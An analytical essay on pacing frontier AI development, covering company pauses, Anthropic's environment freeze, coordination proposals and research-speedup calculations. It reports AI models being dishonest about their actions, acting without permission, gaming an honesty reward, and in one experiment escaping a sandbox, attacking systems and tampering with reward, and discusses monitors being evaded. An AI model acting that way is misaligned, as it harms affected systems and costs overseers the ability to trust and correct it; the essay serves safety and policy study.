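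OpenAI also withheld a finished model. Thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. The company hopes to train further versions from the same base model, and in November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

### Anthropic's month without changes

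The closest real example of matching pace to review came before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was creating RL environments, the simulated tasks models train on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not filter or fix the flawed ones quickly enough.

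In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before models could train on it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards for cheating.

Some human reviewers who could override the monitors dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

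An experiment shows why the backlog was dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that unvetted training tasks can do serious harm, though a model trained only on flawed environments is an extreme case.

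Anthropic had also slowed training by rolling a model back. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. It changed the environments and continued from an earlier copy. Because it had caught the problem early, it discarded only three days of training.

The pause after the summer's incidents had a narrower aim. Anthropic told Axios that it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The monitor used in RL also had to differ from the one used in evaluations, so that training would not teach the model to evade the evaluation monitor.

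### The arguments for slowing down together

Each of these pauses was one company's decision. Anthropic distinguishes them from pacing across the whole field, which would need coordination between companies and governments. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for such coordination.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is starting to happen across the industry. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Because the evaluators' success would not depend on a product launch, they would address an obvious weakness of internal rules.

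Anthropic's pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cyber incidents. Anthropic says that detecting the most worrying behaviour before release remains hard and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. If tests can miss behaviour this serious, a company needs time to watch a model in limited use before building on it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues frame the question as a balance between what self-improving systems could contribute to human progress and how much people are willing to trust them. On this view, the right pace can change. An operator could allow more iterations between audits as the audits find fewer problems, and reduce the number after a failure.

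### Competition, lost benefits and verification

The main objection is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal of 30 November in which OpenAI made this point. OpenAI says its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. Thezvi noted in September that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position, and suggested that Anthropic use that lead to hold back its own next large models.

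In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it did so for competitive reasons. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that a voluntary pledge does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. But Anthropic still paused some of its training later that year, so competition does not rule out a limited stop after a visible failure. A company with competitors would find it harder to accept a long pause to prevent a failure that has not yet happened.

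Slowing down also delays benefits. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that automated researchers could help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and lower the cost of advanced AI. These potential benefits are a reason to give safety research priority when work resumes, as OpenAI did when it moved jobs to its more secure environments. They are a weaker reason to continue running a system that nobody has time to check, because its research would also need checking.

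Verification may be the hardest problem. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work with Astra, and over the following week its RL jobs' use of computing power fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the RL jobs' total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

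Whether this substitution matters depends on the rule's purpose. It did not undermine the aim of keeping Astra out of weakly protected environments. But if the aim had been to slow AI development as a whole, an inspector who watched only Astra would have seen a large slowdown while researchers used nearly as much computing power as before.

OpenAI's November proposal would set successive limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity would miss improvements like the DGM's, since its model, and so its perplexity, stayed the same. The proposal also doesn't say where the first limit lies or what evidence would satisfy it. Thezvi reports that Google,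 OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could settle these questions.

### Is the loop fast enough to need this now?

According to OpenAI's figures, its research organisation used less than one eight-hour day of agent work for every day of human work until June, but 3.1 by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day. Fortune (2026) points out that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much, so the work of checking agents is probably spread very unevenly too.

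OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures of activity, and the record number of experiments per researcher partly reflects the company's larger supply of computing power. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

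A simple calculation shows how the remaining human work holds back the total. If AI does a share $s$ of the work in no time at all, and everything else continues at its old speed, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as fast. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development. If that meant 26% of the working time, the gain from those tasks could not exceed a factor of 1.35. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the true gain may be higher. Even so, it is unsurprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of pace. At a share of 80% the same formula gives a factor of five, so the limit could loosen quickly as automation spreads.

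Faster research becomes self-sustaining only if each gain produces another at least as large. Suppose that an improvement of size $g$ speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of $fg$, which then produces one of $f^2g$, and so on. If $f$ is below 1, the total is

$$g + fg + f^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-f}$$

and the process dies down. If $f$ is 1 or more, it has no such limit. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which corresponds to a value below 1. Progress could still speed up a great deal without crossing that line. With $f$ at 0.5 the original gain doubles, and with $f$ at 0.9 it grows tenfold.

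The evidence therefore does not support the claim that AI development is already accelerating by itself. Neither do the experimental systems, since Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Pace limits are needed even without self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic had to freeze its environments in April because people were reviewing them too slowly, and even a steady flow of new environments would eventually have caused the same backlog.

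A cap on unaudited versions would barely slow a system like the DGM, which is already slow enough for a reviewer to keep up. Large developers already have more output than they can check closely. They could slow down when the number of changes awaiting review grows or when reviewers catch a smaller share of planted faults.
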